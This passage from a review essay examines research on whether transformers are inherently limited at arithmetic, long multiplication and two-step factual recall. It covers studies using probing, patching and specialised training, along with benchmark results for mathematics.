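The errors suggest that some of the same internal patterns persist. Qwen3.5-2B's wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average. When it got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit had the same parity (odd or even) as the correct one 92.7% of the time, compared with 44.4% expected by chance. Bolton and colleagues suggested that the model tracks a digit's parity more reliably than the digit itself. This would fit the wave-like representations found in earlier models, but Bolton and colleagues did not examine Qwen's activations, and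 the Llama and Gemma models did not show the effect.

Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026), in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, tested larger models. They measured the difficulty of a problem by its load:

C = (total digits in both numbers) × (non-zero digits in both numbers)

Two three-digit numbers without zeros have a load of 6 × 6 = 36. Balter and colleagues fitted a curve to each model's accuracy as the load increased. The table shows the accuracy that three of these curves predict for numbers without zeros, written as digits.

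| Digits in each number | Load | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3-VL-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 36 | 91% | 99% | 97% |
| 4 | 64 | 18% | 68% | 72% |
| 5 | 100 | Under 1% | Under 1% | 8% |

Accuracy falls to 50% at a load of 53 for GPT-4o and 69 for GPT-5.4, a gain of about half a digit per number. But Gemini 3.1 Pro made no errors up to a load of 100, and its accuracy began to decline only at around 360, the load of multiplying two ten-digit numbers that each contain one zero.

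Gemini 3.1 Pro also took over an hour on each version of the test, while the others took minutes, and produced at least ten times as many output tokens as they did. This suggests that it wrote out long calculations. Balter and colleagues did not compare the same model with and without written steps, so we can't tell from their results how much of its advantage came from writing out steps.

Even a correct algorithm could become much less accurate on larger numbers if its steps were slightly unreliable. Balter and colleagues point out that if each digit operation fails independently with probability p, a calculation with N operations succeeds with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. If p is 1%, the calculation succeeds 85% of the time with 16 operations and 37% of the time with 100.

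Tools remove most of this difficulty, because the model only has to copy the numbers into a calculator or program and copy the result back. Bolton and colleagues write that commercial models often use tools for larger calculations, but neither team measured accuracy with them.

Models can get around the inferred limit on arithmetic. The best model in Balter and colleagues' test can multiply long numbers, apparently by writing out many intermediate steps, and models can also use tools. The limit may still hold when models answer directly, at least for small general-purpose models. Models trained specially to multiply are a separate case.

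### Mathematics and general capability

The broader forecast of a plateau has fared much worse. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. When Epoch launched the tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. According to QbitAI's article *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and then solved the only problem that no AI had yet solved.

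The two scores are not strictly comparable, because the problems changed in between. The original set had 50 problems. In June 2026, Epoch addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and the corrected set has 43 problems.

Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, shows a steadier rise, with no leveling off. The highest score was 147 in April 2025, when Mims's article appeared, and 167 in September 2026. That increase is about 14 points a year, which matches Epoch's estimate of the trend since September 2024.

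The models' successes also go beyond benchmarks with known answers. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* reports that in May 2026 a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics.

None of this shows that heuristics have disappeared from the forward pass. A person multiplying two ten-digit numbers on paper needs only the products of single digits, simple addition and somewhere to write the results. A model could likewise use a collection of heuristics for each small step and still complete a long calculation, as long as the steps are reliable and it writes them down in the right order. The mathematics scores measure whether the final answer is correct, and the index combines such scores, so neither shows how the model produced each token. Quanta Magazine notes that the leading models' inner workings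 remain trade secrets.

### Did training change enough to vindicate the sceptics?

A defender of the original concern could argue that later progress supports it. Starting with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, developers trained "reasoning models" to write long chains of intermediate steps, typically using reinforcement learning that rewards outputs leading to correct answers. This was arguably the kind of change to training that Nikankin and colleagues had in mind.

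Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, explains reasoning models in a way that allows heuristics a large role. He told Quanta Magazine that the models probably do not learn the algorithms behind most problems. He hypothesizes that they perform "approximate retrieval", somewhere between pattern matching and reasoning, and that the written steps make it easier to retrieve something useful. Mathematics and programming suit this approach because computers can check the results, which provides a clear training signal.

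Several experiments raise doubts about whether the written steps describe real reasoning. Kambhampati's group replaced a model's correct steps with incorrect or irrelevant ones, and its performance on a formal reasoning task did not fall. In a 2024 study from New York University, strings of dots could work in place of readable steps. These results suggest that extra passes or tokens can help even when their content doesn't explain the answer. They don't show that written content is useless in long multiplication, where later steps depend on earlier results.

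Attributing the later gains to new training methods is a better defense of Nikankin and colleagues' claim than of Mims's. Mims placed the limit in the architecture, and his article already mentioned reasoning models among the recent advances. Kambhampati himself regards reasoning models as language models with more specific training and "no extra magic". If he is right, the later gains did not require a new architecture.

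Models may still be brittle outside familiar cases. In 2025, researchers at Apple reported that the accuracy of reasoning models collapsed completely under surprisingly simple conditions. Researchers at the Santa Fe Institute found that models could do well on visual puzzles with superficial shortcuts. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the Apple results came from a quirk in the training of models that are now obsolete, and that models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have the problem. He did not cite a repeat of the experiment, and said it would be interesting to revisit the results. All the researchers the magazine interviewed accepted that failures in smaller, open models may not carry over to the newest systems.

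Mitchell now says of reasoning models that "it works", but she still wants them to reach the right answer for the right reason, so that people can trust them where answers are hard to check. High scores on checkable problems can't fully address this concern about reliability.

Later models have outgrown the ceiling claim as a forecast of performance. The leading models of April 2025 could already write out their reasoning, and later models that also did so solved problems far beyond the earlier models' abilities. The narrower claim that reliance on heuristics prevents models from handling truly unfamiliar problems is undecided, because neither the mathematics results nor the reported failures show how mechanisms inside the newest models lead to success or failure on such problems. Both claims are borderline cases of a limit inferred from internals, since much of Mims's evidence came from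 the routes that small, specialised models produced rather than from their internals.

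## Long multiplication: a missing dependency and the training that supplied it

General-purpose models quickly lose accuracy as numbers get longer when they have to multiply without written steps. Researchers have also trained models specifically to multiply, which tests the supposed limit more directly because they can change the training while keeping the architecture the same.

### Fragments of calculations seen in training

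*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) studied tasks with many dependent steps, including long multiplication. It described each calculation as a computation graph, which links each result to the numbers it was calculated from. For 7 × 49, the graph starts with the digits 7, 4 and 9. Multiplying 7 by 9 gives 63, which supplies the last digit, 3, and a carry of 6. Multiplying 7 by 4 gives 28, and adding the carry gives 34, so the answer is 343. Longer numbers produce graphs with more steps in sequence and more in parallel.

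GPT-4 correctly answered 59% of multiplication problems with two three-digit numbers. *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2024) later reported 60% accuracy on problems of the same size, but only 6% on problems with two four-digit numbers.

Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems to test whether more practice would be enough. It became nearly perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on, but its accuracy fell sharply on larger ones. Fine-tuning it to write out the steps produced the same pattern. The researchers then continued training long after accuracy on familiar sizes had stopped improving, in case a general method emerged late. The extra training did not improve accuracy on larger problems, and it cost $50,000 for the version without written steps.

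The researchers also searched the training data for an explanation. For each intermediate number in a model's written calculation, they took all the steps that led to it and counted how often that fragment of the calculation occurred in training. Fragments from correctly solved problems occurred much more often than those from incorrectly solved ones. The researchers concluded that transformers match fragments they have seen before, without necessarily learning a general procedure. They also found signs of memorised answers. When they tested products of a four-digit and a two-digit number, a size absent from training, 82.3% of the correct answers followed written steps that contained at least one error.

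The evidence about fragments is a correlation that may have another cause. For example, calculations with many zeros could be easier and also share more fragments with the training data. Dziri and colleagues had no access to the models' activations and inferred the internal strategy from outputs and training data, so their claim is a borderline case of a limit inferred from internals.

They argued that transformers "could be inherently limited in solving compositionally complex tasks out-of-the-box", partly because small errors compound over many steps, as in Balter and colleagues' formula. They acknowledged that transformers can in principle represent solutions to all the tasks they studied, and that their budget had limited how far they could extend the training. Their argument also leaves open how far training can reduce the error rate at each step.

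### Removing the written steps

A model can learn from written steps without having to produce them later. In *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023), Deng, Prasad and colleagues trained a "teacher" model to write out its calculations. They then trained a second model to predict some of the teacher's internal activations from the question alone, and a third to turn these predictions into an answer. Together, the second and third models answered questions without writing out any steps.

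With this method, the 24-layer GPT-2 Medium correctly multiplied two five-digit numbers 96% of the time, compared with 2% after ordinary fine-tuning. GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers, was correct only 10% of the time. The researchers suggested that the method might need enough layers for the intermediate calculations.

A simpler method soon brought the 12-layer model to 95%. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, trained it to write out its steps and then removed them a few at a time. For 12 × 34, the model receives the digits in reverse, as 2 1 × 4 3. It first learns to write the partial products 48 and 360, also reversed, followed by the answer:

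| Stage | Written steps | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 1 | 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 2 | + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 3 | 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 4 | 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 6 | None | 8 0 4 |

At each stage, the model must calculate internally what it no longer writes down. By the end, it goes straight from the question to 408. The table below shows accuracy without written steps, including results from both studies. GPT-4 received five solved examples but no fine-tuning.

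| Model and training | 4 × 4 digits | 5 × 5 | 7 × 7 | 9 × 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, prompted | 4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Small, ordinary fine-tuning | 29% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Small, with a teacher | 97% | 10% | Not tested | Not tested |
| GPT-2 Small, steps removed gradually | 100% | 95% | 95% | 99% |

Multiplying two nine-digit numbers requires 81 single-digit multiplications. If errors in these were independent and the only source of failure, 99% accuracy on the full product would mean an error rate of about 0.012% on each one. Errors still accumulate, but training made them rare enough for the model to solve problems of this size.

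The training was slow and unreliable. The written steps for a nine-digit problem took up 246 tokens, and the researchers removed eight per pass through the training data. When they removed 16 at a time in an experiment with seven-digit numbers, training failed. Of two nine-digit runs that differed only in their random seed, one succeeded and one failed. With 11-digit numbers, the model never learned to multiply without any written steps, though it could skip some of them and still answer more than 70% of problems correctly.

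These models still take a separate forward pass for each answer digit. They write the last digit first, so they can use the digits they have already written to calculate the next one.

### The claim about the architecture

Two other projects trained transformers to multiply long numbers without showing them written steps. *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic* (2023) describes training GPT-2 Small on numbers padded to a common length, with the digits of the product reversed. When one number had 12 digits, accuracy was at least 99% for every length of the other, up to 15 digits. With a maximum of 20 digits, results were unsatisfactory for larger numbers. Qiu and colleagues reached 99.9% accuracy in multiplying two five-digit numbers with a tiny transformer by combining more layers, reversed digits and additional simple examples.

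The claim that transformers are inherently unable to do long multiplication therefore no longer holds for numbers of these lengths. It fairly described how the models in Dziri and colleagues' study performed, but differently trained transformers, some far smaller than GPT-3, succeeded without writing out the steps.

Their finding about unfamiliar sizes has held up better. The successful models were trained on numbers as long as those they were tested on, and GPT-3 had also done well under that condition. In *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers*, Kasliwal (2026) trained small transformers to write out their steps on problems with numbers of up to three digits, and their accuracy on four-digit numbers was 0%.

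Kasliwal's models also scored only between 0% and 8% on multiplication at familiar lengths. They calculated the single-digit products correctly, but the prescribed method then required them to add as many as nine numbers in one step, and written steps help only if the model can carry out each one reliably.

### One digit in the middle

Ordinary fine-tuning still failed where gradual removal succeeded. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) investigated why by comparing the internals of a successful model and a failed one. They suspected that the failed model was missing a long-range dependency, in which a digit of the answer depends on input digits far away in the sequence.

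Number the digits of each factor from the right, starting at 0, so that a₀ is the ones digit of the first factor and b₀ that of the second. Column k of the product collects every pair of digits whose positions add up to k:

sₖ = sum of aᵢbⱼ over all i + j = k

The running sum adds the carry from the column to the right, and determines both the answer digit and the next carry:

ĉₖ = sₖ + rₖ₋₁

cₖ = ĉₖ mod 10

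rₖ = ⌊ĉₖ / 10⌋

Here cₖ is the answer digit, rₖ is the carry to the next column, and r₋₁ = 0. The brackets mean rounding down. For 4,738 × 2,956, the first four columns are:

| Column | Digit products | Sum | Carry in | Running sum | Digit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ones) | 8×6 | 48 | 0 | 48 | 8 | 4 |
| 1 (tens) | 3×6 + 8×5 | 58 | 4 | 62 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 (hundreds) | 7×6 + 3×5 + 8×9 | 129 | 6 | 135 | 5 | 13 |
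| 3 (thousands) | 4×6 + 7×5 + 3×9 + 8×2 | 102 | 13 | 115 | 5 | 11 |

The thousands digit of the product, 14,005,528, is 5. Computing it requires all eight input digits and ten digit products, four from its own column and six from the columns to its right. A model that used only the four products in the thousands column would get 102 and write 2. The ones digit depends on only one product.

The running sum condenses all of this into one number, so a model that has 135 for the hundreds column doesn't need to use the six products behind it again. Bai and colleagues therefore looked for the running sum in the models' activations.

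### Two models with the same architecture

They trained two transformers from scratch on 80,800 products of four-digit numbers. Both had two layers with four attention heads each, the smallest design that worked when training began with written steps and gradually removed them. The model trained this way reached 100% accuracy. The model that saw only questions and answers got about 81% of individual digits right but only about 1% of complete answers, and training it for more than four times as long made no difference.

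The researchers trained linear probes to read the running sum from each model's second layer, after the attention heads and before the MLP. The errors were much smaller for the successful model, which suggests that the unsuccessful one lacked an accurate running sum. A linear probe can miss information stored in another form, but a second test supported the same conclusion. The researchers replaced one input digit with another and measured how the scores for each answer digit changed. Some of the input digits needed to compute the middle answer digits had no effect on them in the unsuccessful model but had the expected effect in the successful one.

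The successful model's attention heads collected digit products in the first layer and retrieved them in the second. Each first-layer head attended to a pair of digits and left a combination of their representations at the current position. Second-layer heads then looked up the positions that held the required pairs.

In the example above, the hundreds digit depends on the products 7×6, 3×5 and 8×9. The model collects the digits for the first product at the position of b₀ and those for the other two at the position of b₂. After writing the ones digit, it collects the digits for 3×6 and 8×5, which it needs for the carry. Two heads in the second layer then attend to these positions. Bai and colleagues inferred this arrangement from attention patterns averaged over 1,000 products. They also found that the successful model represented digits with Fourier features, which the unsuccessful one lacked.

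During ordinary training, the model learned the two rightmost digits and the leftmost one almost immediately, and the hundreds digit later. It never learned the four digits in between. Bai and colleagues concluded that training had reached a local optimum, where small changes to the weights no longer led towards the missing dependency. Qiu and colleagues had earlier attributed the difficulty of multiplication to long chains of carries and the need to store intermediate results. In a model that multiplied by a single digit, they found attention heads that covered only three neighbouring digits at a time, although a chain of carries can involve four or more.

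To test their explanation, Bai and colleagues added a second objective to ordinary training. They attached a small linear regression to each of two attention heads in the second layer and penalised errors in its prediction of the running sum:

L = L_answer + λ × (mean squared error of the predicted running sums)

L_answer is the usual penalty for wrong answer tokens, and λ sets the weight of the additional penalty. With this change, the two-layer model reached 99% without seeing written steps. The architecture could therefore represent a solution, and a hint about the missing quantity was enough for the model to learn it. However, someone who already knows how multiplication works has to supply the running sums for the hint.

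### Does a larger model help?

A model with 12 layers and eight heads also remained at about 1% after ordinary training, so Bai and colleagues wrote that "scaling does not help". They concluded more generally that the standard recipe, gradient descent on next-token prediction, does not encourage transformers to learn the right long-range dependencies.

The 12-layer experiment shows that adding layers and heads was not enough in Bai and colleagues' setup. Deng and colleagues had already got much better results from ordinary fine-tuning in 2023, starting from pre-trained GPT-2 models and using 808,000 examples, ten times as many as Bai and colleagues used. On four-digit numbers, GPT-2 Small scored 29%, Medium 76% and Large 34%. All three scored well above 1%, but the largest model did worse than the middle one, so size alone doesn't explain the differences.

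Bai and colleagues also cited a model with two billion parameters that levelled off at 95%. This was the largest version of MathGLM, a family of models trained for arithmetic. Deng and colleagues' 2024 comparison shows how accuracy without written steps changed with size:

| MathGLM parameters | 4 × 4 digits | 5 × 5 digits |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 80% | 56% |
| 500 million | 90% | 60% |
| 2 billion | 95% | 90% |

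Larger models made far fewer errors. The largest learned from 50 million progressively harder examples, so training data may account for much of the difference from Bai and colleagues' models. Their statement about scaling therefore applies to models like theirs, trained from scratch on a small dataset, not to ordinary training in general.

### Is the dependency part of multiplication?

Wei (2026) rejected the diagnosis in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*. When people multiply on paper, each step involves only nearby digits and a carry. Wei argued that the long-range dependency arises only because researchers write the numbers in a single line and give the model a fixed number of layers.

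Wei arranged the products of binary digits in a grid, with one cell for each pair. At every step, the products move diagonally towards the first column, where each cell keeps the remainder after division by 2 and passes the carry to the next cell. In binary, 3 × 3 is 11 × 11, and the first column changes as follows:

| Place value | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
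| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The final column represents 1 + 8 = 9. No cell ever needs information from outside its immediate neighbourhood.

Wei trained a neural cellular automaton, a small network that applies the same local rule to every cell repeatedly. It had 321 parameters and trained on numbers of two to six bits. It made no errors on numbers of up to 4,096 bits, about 683 times the longest training length, although Wei tested only 50 pairs at each of the larger sizes. According to Wei, earlier methods had extended transformers to at most two or three times their training length.

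However, the grid the automaton received already contained every digit product, so it only had to add them up. Wei also generated the training examples with the correct rule and showed the network the right result of every step, which is closer to training with written steps than to training on questions and answers. The experiment covered only binary numbers. Wei expects decimal numbers to require a more elaborate encoding because their digits produce larger products and carries.

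Transformers still had difficulty when Wei gave them the same grid and the same training. They learned to predict single steps perfectly, but their accuracy fell to zero when they had to apply the rule repeatedly to numbers longer than those in training.

The automaton needed 4,106 steps for 4,096-bit numbers. A carry can still travel from one end of the number to the other, but Wei doesn't count this as a long-range dependency because the carry moves one cell at a time. A two-layer transformer can't spread the work over thousands of steps within one pass, so the dependency is real for that design. Wei's result is better evidence that multiplication becomes easy when a model can take many small steps than that Bai and colleagues misunderstood their model.

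### Spaces between the digits

A smaller layout change did help transformers. Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, trained six-layer models from scratch on a million products of four-digit numbers, with no written steps and no additional objective. When the digits were next to each other, the model got 1% of answers right. When a space token separated them, three runs reached 78%, 80% and 89%.

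The models wrote the answer from left to right, starting with the digit that depends on the longest chain of carries. Unlike Deng and colleagues' models, they could not use the digits to its right to work it out, which makes this a harder test.

Satariyan and colleagues suggest that the spaces help because they let the model prepare each digit at a position that has no digit of its own to represent. A transformer predicts each token from the position before it, so without spaces, the position that holds one digit also has to prepare the next. The researchers have not yet tested this explanation against others, such as the spaces providing more positions for computation or aligning the columns better.

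At these spaces, the researchers found the carry that Bai and colleagues' failed model had lacked. The activations formed a ring, and the angle around it corresponded to the size of the carry. To check whether the model used this information, they replaced the activations at one space with those from another product that had a different carry and, nearly always, the same column sum. For the thousands digit, doing this after the fifth of the six layers changed the answer to match the new carry in 84% of cases. In the worked example, replacing the carry of 13 with 8 would change the running sum from 115 to 110 and the digit from 5 to 0.

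Because the two products had matching column sums, this test doesn't show whether the model stores the carry or the running sum. For some other columns, copying one position had only a partial effect, apparently because the model first assembles the carry at a neighbouring position. Most of the remaining errors were off by one, as they would be if the model's carry were slightly wrong.

Nikankin and colleagues studied general language models and found heuristics rather than an explicit carry. Satariyan and colleagues see no contradiction, because those models' training data never forced them to learn systematic carrying. Their own data contained extra examples with many carries, which may have contributed to the success. They ran the version without spaces between digits only once, and it failed despite six layers and about 12 times as many examples, which supports part of what Bai and colleagues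 reported.

The claim that ordinary training fails to teach transformers the long-range dependency no longer holds. The models with spaces learned from questions and answers alone, with the usual next-token objective, and patching confirmed that they used information about the carry. Ordinary training is still less dependable than the alternatives on this task. Even the best of the three runs got 11% of the products wrong, while Bai and colleagues' much smaller model made no errors after learning from written steps.

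## Two-step recall: facts said to be looked up too late

In the prompt "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", John Lennon is the bridge entity, the unnamed item that connects the two facts a model needs. A model that answers without writing out steps must look up both facts in one forward pass, and it can't begin the second lookup until it has the result of the first.

Earlier research suggested that transformers store a fact mostly in the MLPs of a few neighbouring layers. If so, a model that identifies Lennon at layer 20 but stores the fact about his marriage at layer 10 would identify him too late to look it up. Biran and colleagues investigated whether this explains why models can often recall both facts separately but fail to combine them.

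### Following the first fact through the layers

The researchers generated 82,020 two-step questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and tested six models with 6.9 to 70 billion parameters. Models can sometimes guess an answer from part of a question, so the researchers dropped any question that a model answered correctly from a fragment such as "The spouse of Imagine is". For each model, they then drew one sample of questions it had answered correctly in full and another of questions it had failed despite answering each step correctly by itself. Each sample contained between 172 and 656 questions, so the internal analysis left out most of the 82,020.

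To find the layer at which a model identified Lennon, the researchers used a method called Patchscopes. They saved the activation at the word "Imagine" and used it to replace the activation at the final x of a different prompt, which listed names with short descriptions, such as "Samsung: Samsung is a South Korean multinational corporation". If the model continued with John Lennon's name, the saved activation encoded him. They looked for Yoko Ono in the same way at the last word of the question. The table shows the results for LLaMA 3 8B, which has 32 layers.

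| Measurement | Correct answers | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge entity decoded at the end of the first step | 46% | 46% |
| Average layer where it first appeared | 8.9 | 11.9 |
| Final answer decoded at the last word | 74% | 40% |
| Average layer where it first appeared | 13.5 | 17.2 |

In all six models, the bridge entity appeared on average in earlier layers than the final answer. In LLaMA 3 8B, it appeared three layers later in failures than in successes, as we would expect if the first lookup had finished too late. Four of the six models showed some delay in failures, but in the other two the bridge entity appeared slightly earlier.

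### Feeding later activity back into earlier layers

Biran and colleagues tested their explanation with a method they called back-patching. They ran a model on a question and saved the activation at one position in a later layer. They then ran the question again and inserted the saved activation at the same position in an earlier layer. This let the model process the result of its first lookup with layers it had already passed, including any that stored the second fact.

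Depending on the model and the position, back-patching corrected between 32% and 66% of the failures. The highest figure came from Pythia 6.9B.

These figures count a failure as corrected if any pair of a later and an earlier layer produced the right answer. A 32-layer model has 496 such pairs, so there are many chances for one to succeed by accident. If each pair independently had a 0.2% chance of doing so, at least one would succeed in about 63% of cases (1 − 0.998⁴⁹⁶).

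Chance probably doesn't explain the whole result. Real layer pairs are not independent, and the successful ones in LLaMA 2 13B followed a pattern. At the last word, for example, moving activations from upper layers to low ones worked best. But the 66% measures what back-patching could achieve with a perfect choice of layers for each question, not how often a late lookup caused the failure. Biran and colleagues acknowledged that back-patching is not practical unless someone can choose the layers in advance, and they expected that having the model write out its steps would work far better.

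The corrections may work because earlier layers store facts that later ones lack, or simply because the model benefits from more processing. Biran and colleagues allowed for both, writing that their results "could point to an inherent limitation of the transformer architecture". In their view, the model might run out of layers, pass on information before it is complete, or have access only to the knowledge in its upper layers for the second step.

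This suggestion covers an architecture at any size, the broadest of the four scopes, but the experiments directly support only a claim about these models as prompted, the narrowest. The same models also answered hundreds of two-step questions correctly, so the limitation could only be in how reliably transformers combine facts.

### Countries work and years don't

A correct answer doesn't prove that a model combined two facts. Suppose a question asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The model could recall that she was born in 1984 and then that the United States hosted the Games that year. But it could also give the right answer because its training text often mentions Johansson together with the United States.

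An earlier paper led by Sohee Yang, *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024), had suggested that models develop some ability to combine facts internally. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024), Yang, Kassner and colleagues argued that neither that paper nor the study by Biran and colleagues, which Yang co-wrote, had adequately ruled out such shortcuts. They tested 41 models on 7,232 questions selected so that the starting item and answer never appeared together in a collection of 4.8 billion documents.

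The measure was how often a model answered the two-step question correctly when it knew both facts, excluding cases where it could guess the answer or wrote down the bridge entity. The table shows the results for the two best models.

| Model | All questions | Bridge entity is a country | Bridge entity is a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.4% | 82.6% | 6.7% |
| GPT-4o | 7.6% | 84.5% | 5.7% |

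The overall scores mostly reflect the mix of questions. The bridge entity is a year in 6,975 questions and a country in only 166. The 7.6% alone makes GPT-4o look almost incapable of two-step recall, whereas a test made up of country questions would make it look mostly successful. The high scores also come from a small sample.

GPT-4o scored 92.8% overall when it could write out its steps. Larger models were only slightly better than smaller ones at answering directly, but much better when they could write out their steps. When Yang and colleagues built a similar set of questions without their precautions against shortcuts, the models' average score was about three times as high.

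The researchers could not inspect the private training data of most models, so some of the remaining questions may have had shortcuts. But they had the complete training data of OLMo 7B, a small open model, and could confirm that the relevant pairs never appeared together in it. OLMo learned both facts for 110 questions and answered 13 of these questions correctly at some point during training. For 12 of the 13, it learned the separate facts before it began to answer the combined question. Even a small model can therefore combine facts it learned separately, though it rarely does.

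Yang and colleagues suspect that countries work better as bridge entities because training text more often presents facts about a country together or already combined. They applied Patchscopes to Mistral 7B and decoded the bridge entity more often when it was a country than when it was a year. Many of the failures with years may therefore begin with the first lookup rather than with a second lookup that comes too late.

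### From Dallas to Austin through Texas

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found a clear example of two-step recall with the tracing method they also used on addition. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model answered "Austin", and the trace showed that features for Texas linked Dallas to Austin. When the researchers replaced these features with ones for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento".

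The trace also contained a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model used a shortcut alongside the two-step route. Yang and colleagues' filter would remove this question, because many documents mention both cities. But the switch to Sacramento shows that the intermediate step affected the answer despite the shortcut, though a single example can't show how often this happens.

### Combining two invented facts

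Invented facts avoid the problem of unknown training data. In *The Two-Hop Curse*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, GPT-4o and two other models on facts about fictional people. For example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. The training data contained 693 such pairs, with each fact worded in 30 ways. For 450 of the pairs, it also contained the two-step question ("In which city was Russ's spouse born?"), answered both directly and with written steps. The models could therefore practise combining facts before the researchers tested them on the other 243 pairs.

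All four models learned to answer the new two-step questions when they wrote out the steps, but did no better than chance when they didn't. The two models whose probabilities the researchers could measure gave the correct city no higher probability than a random city from the test. The models showed no sign of even a partial ability to combine the facts without writing out the steps.

Llama 3 8B did better when both facts appeared in the same training document, or when the researchers included them in the prompt. Its failure therefore depended on having learned the facts separately.

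Balesni and colleagues then tested whether the order of the layers caused the failures. If a model stored facts at random depths, the first fact would be in an earlier layer than the second about half of the time. If layer order were the only problem, the models should therefore have answered about half of the questions correctly, but they answered almost none.

The researchers also tried storing the facts in the order the model would need them. They trained only the lower layers of Llama 3 8B, up to layer 12, on facts like Russ's marriage, and only layers 12 to 24 on facts like Hay's birthplace. They then trained all the layers on two-step questions, but the model still did little better than chance on new ones.

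This is evidence that layer order isn't the whole explanation, but it could still be one cause. The staged training also made the model worse at recalling single facts, and the last stage could have changed where the model stored them.

In another experiment, Balesni and colleagues added a training objective that rewarded Llama 3 8B for representing the bridge entity at layer 10. The model learned to do this for the training questions, but not for new ones. They suggested that the two lookups might use incompatible representations. The model learns to produce "Hay" as an output when it learns about Russ's marriage, but receives "Hay" as an input when it learns about Hay's birthplace. Nothing in this training requires it to represent Hay the same way in both roles.

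### From a curse to a set of lessons

The first version of the paper was titled *The Two-Hop Curse: LLMs trained on A→B, B→C fail to learn A→C*. Its abstract stated that models "completely fail" to combine facts from different documents, and that the results suggested they "lack a general capability for latent multihop reasoning". The paper suggested that this might be a fundamental limitation, like models' difficulty in reversing a fact they have learned. Such a limitation would make AI agents easier to oversee, because they would have to write out any complex plans.

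The abstract of the revised version, *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, concludes that language models can do two-step reasoning without writing out the steps. It also warns that results can mislead, because artificial experiments can make models fail and shortcuts can let them succeed.

The main reason for the change was an experiment that combined an invented fact with a real one. For example, the invented fact might link a fictional person to a real chemical element, and the model would then have to say when that element was discovered. Llama 3 8B answered about 20% of such questions correctly without writing out intermediate steps, though its accuracy varied widely between categories. It could not have memorised these answers, because the people were invented for the experiment.

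The original claim, as broadly stated in the paper's title, was therefore wrong about the same model. It also fits poorly with the results for GPT-4o, which failed to combine invented facts but answered most of Yang and colleagues' country questions correctly.

The revised paper still found large gaps with real facts. Balesni and colleagues tested a range of models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from early 2025, on questions from Biran and colleagues' collection. Many of the models scored zero in most categories of question without written steps, but most had some success in at least half of the categories when they could write steps out. The researchers left out reasoning models because they couldn't always stop them from writing out steps, so these results may not apply to the leading systems of 2026.

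### The identity bridge

If the problem is that a model represents "Hay" differently as an input and as an output, training might connect the two. Lin, Chen and Xu (2025) tried this in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* by adding "identity bridge" examples, in which the model receives a bridge entity and has to repeat it.

They trained small transformers from scratch on single facts and never showed them a two-step question. To check whether the models could use the result of the first lookup as an input, they copied that result into the position of the bridge entity in a question about the second fact. Without the identity bridge, the copied result never produced the right answer. With it, 12-layer models based on the designs of LLaMA, Qwen3 and Gemma answered new two-step questions almost perfectly in the simplest setting, with only one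 type of first fact. Accuracy fell steadily as the number of types rose to nine.

The models may not have performed two lookups. The identity bridge also worked in a single-layer model that only adds up the contributions of the words in a question and so can't look up one fact and then another. Lin and colleagues found that this model learned a direct association between the first item and the answer.

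A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a table has an entry for each pair (input word, answer), recording how strongly the word favours the answer. Training on the two facts sets the entries for (Russ, Hay) and (Hay, Showing) to 1. The identity bridge sets the entry for (Hay, Hay) to 1. No example determines x, the entry for (Russ, Showing).

| Input | Hay | Showing |
|---|---|---|
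| Russ | 1 | x |
| Hay | 1 | 1 |

Gradient descent in this kind of model tends to find the table with the smallest nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values). This favours tables whose rows share a pattern. For values of x up to 1, the norm here is √(x² − 2x + 5), which falls from 2.24 at x = 0 to 2 at x = 1. The model therefore learns to associate Russ with Showing, although they never appeared together in a training example. Words such as "spouse" and "birth city" then determine whether it answers with a person or a city.

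Without the identity bridge, training doesn't determine the entry for Hay and Hay either. The norm is at its minimum of 2 when that entry and x are both 0, so minimizing it doesn't lead the model to connect Russ with Showing.

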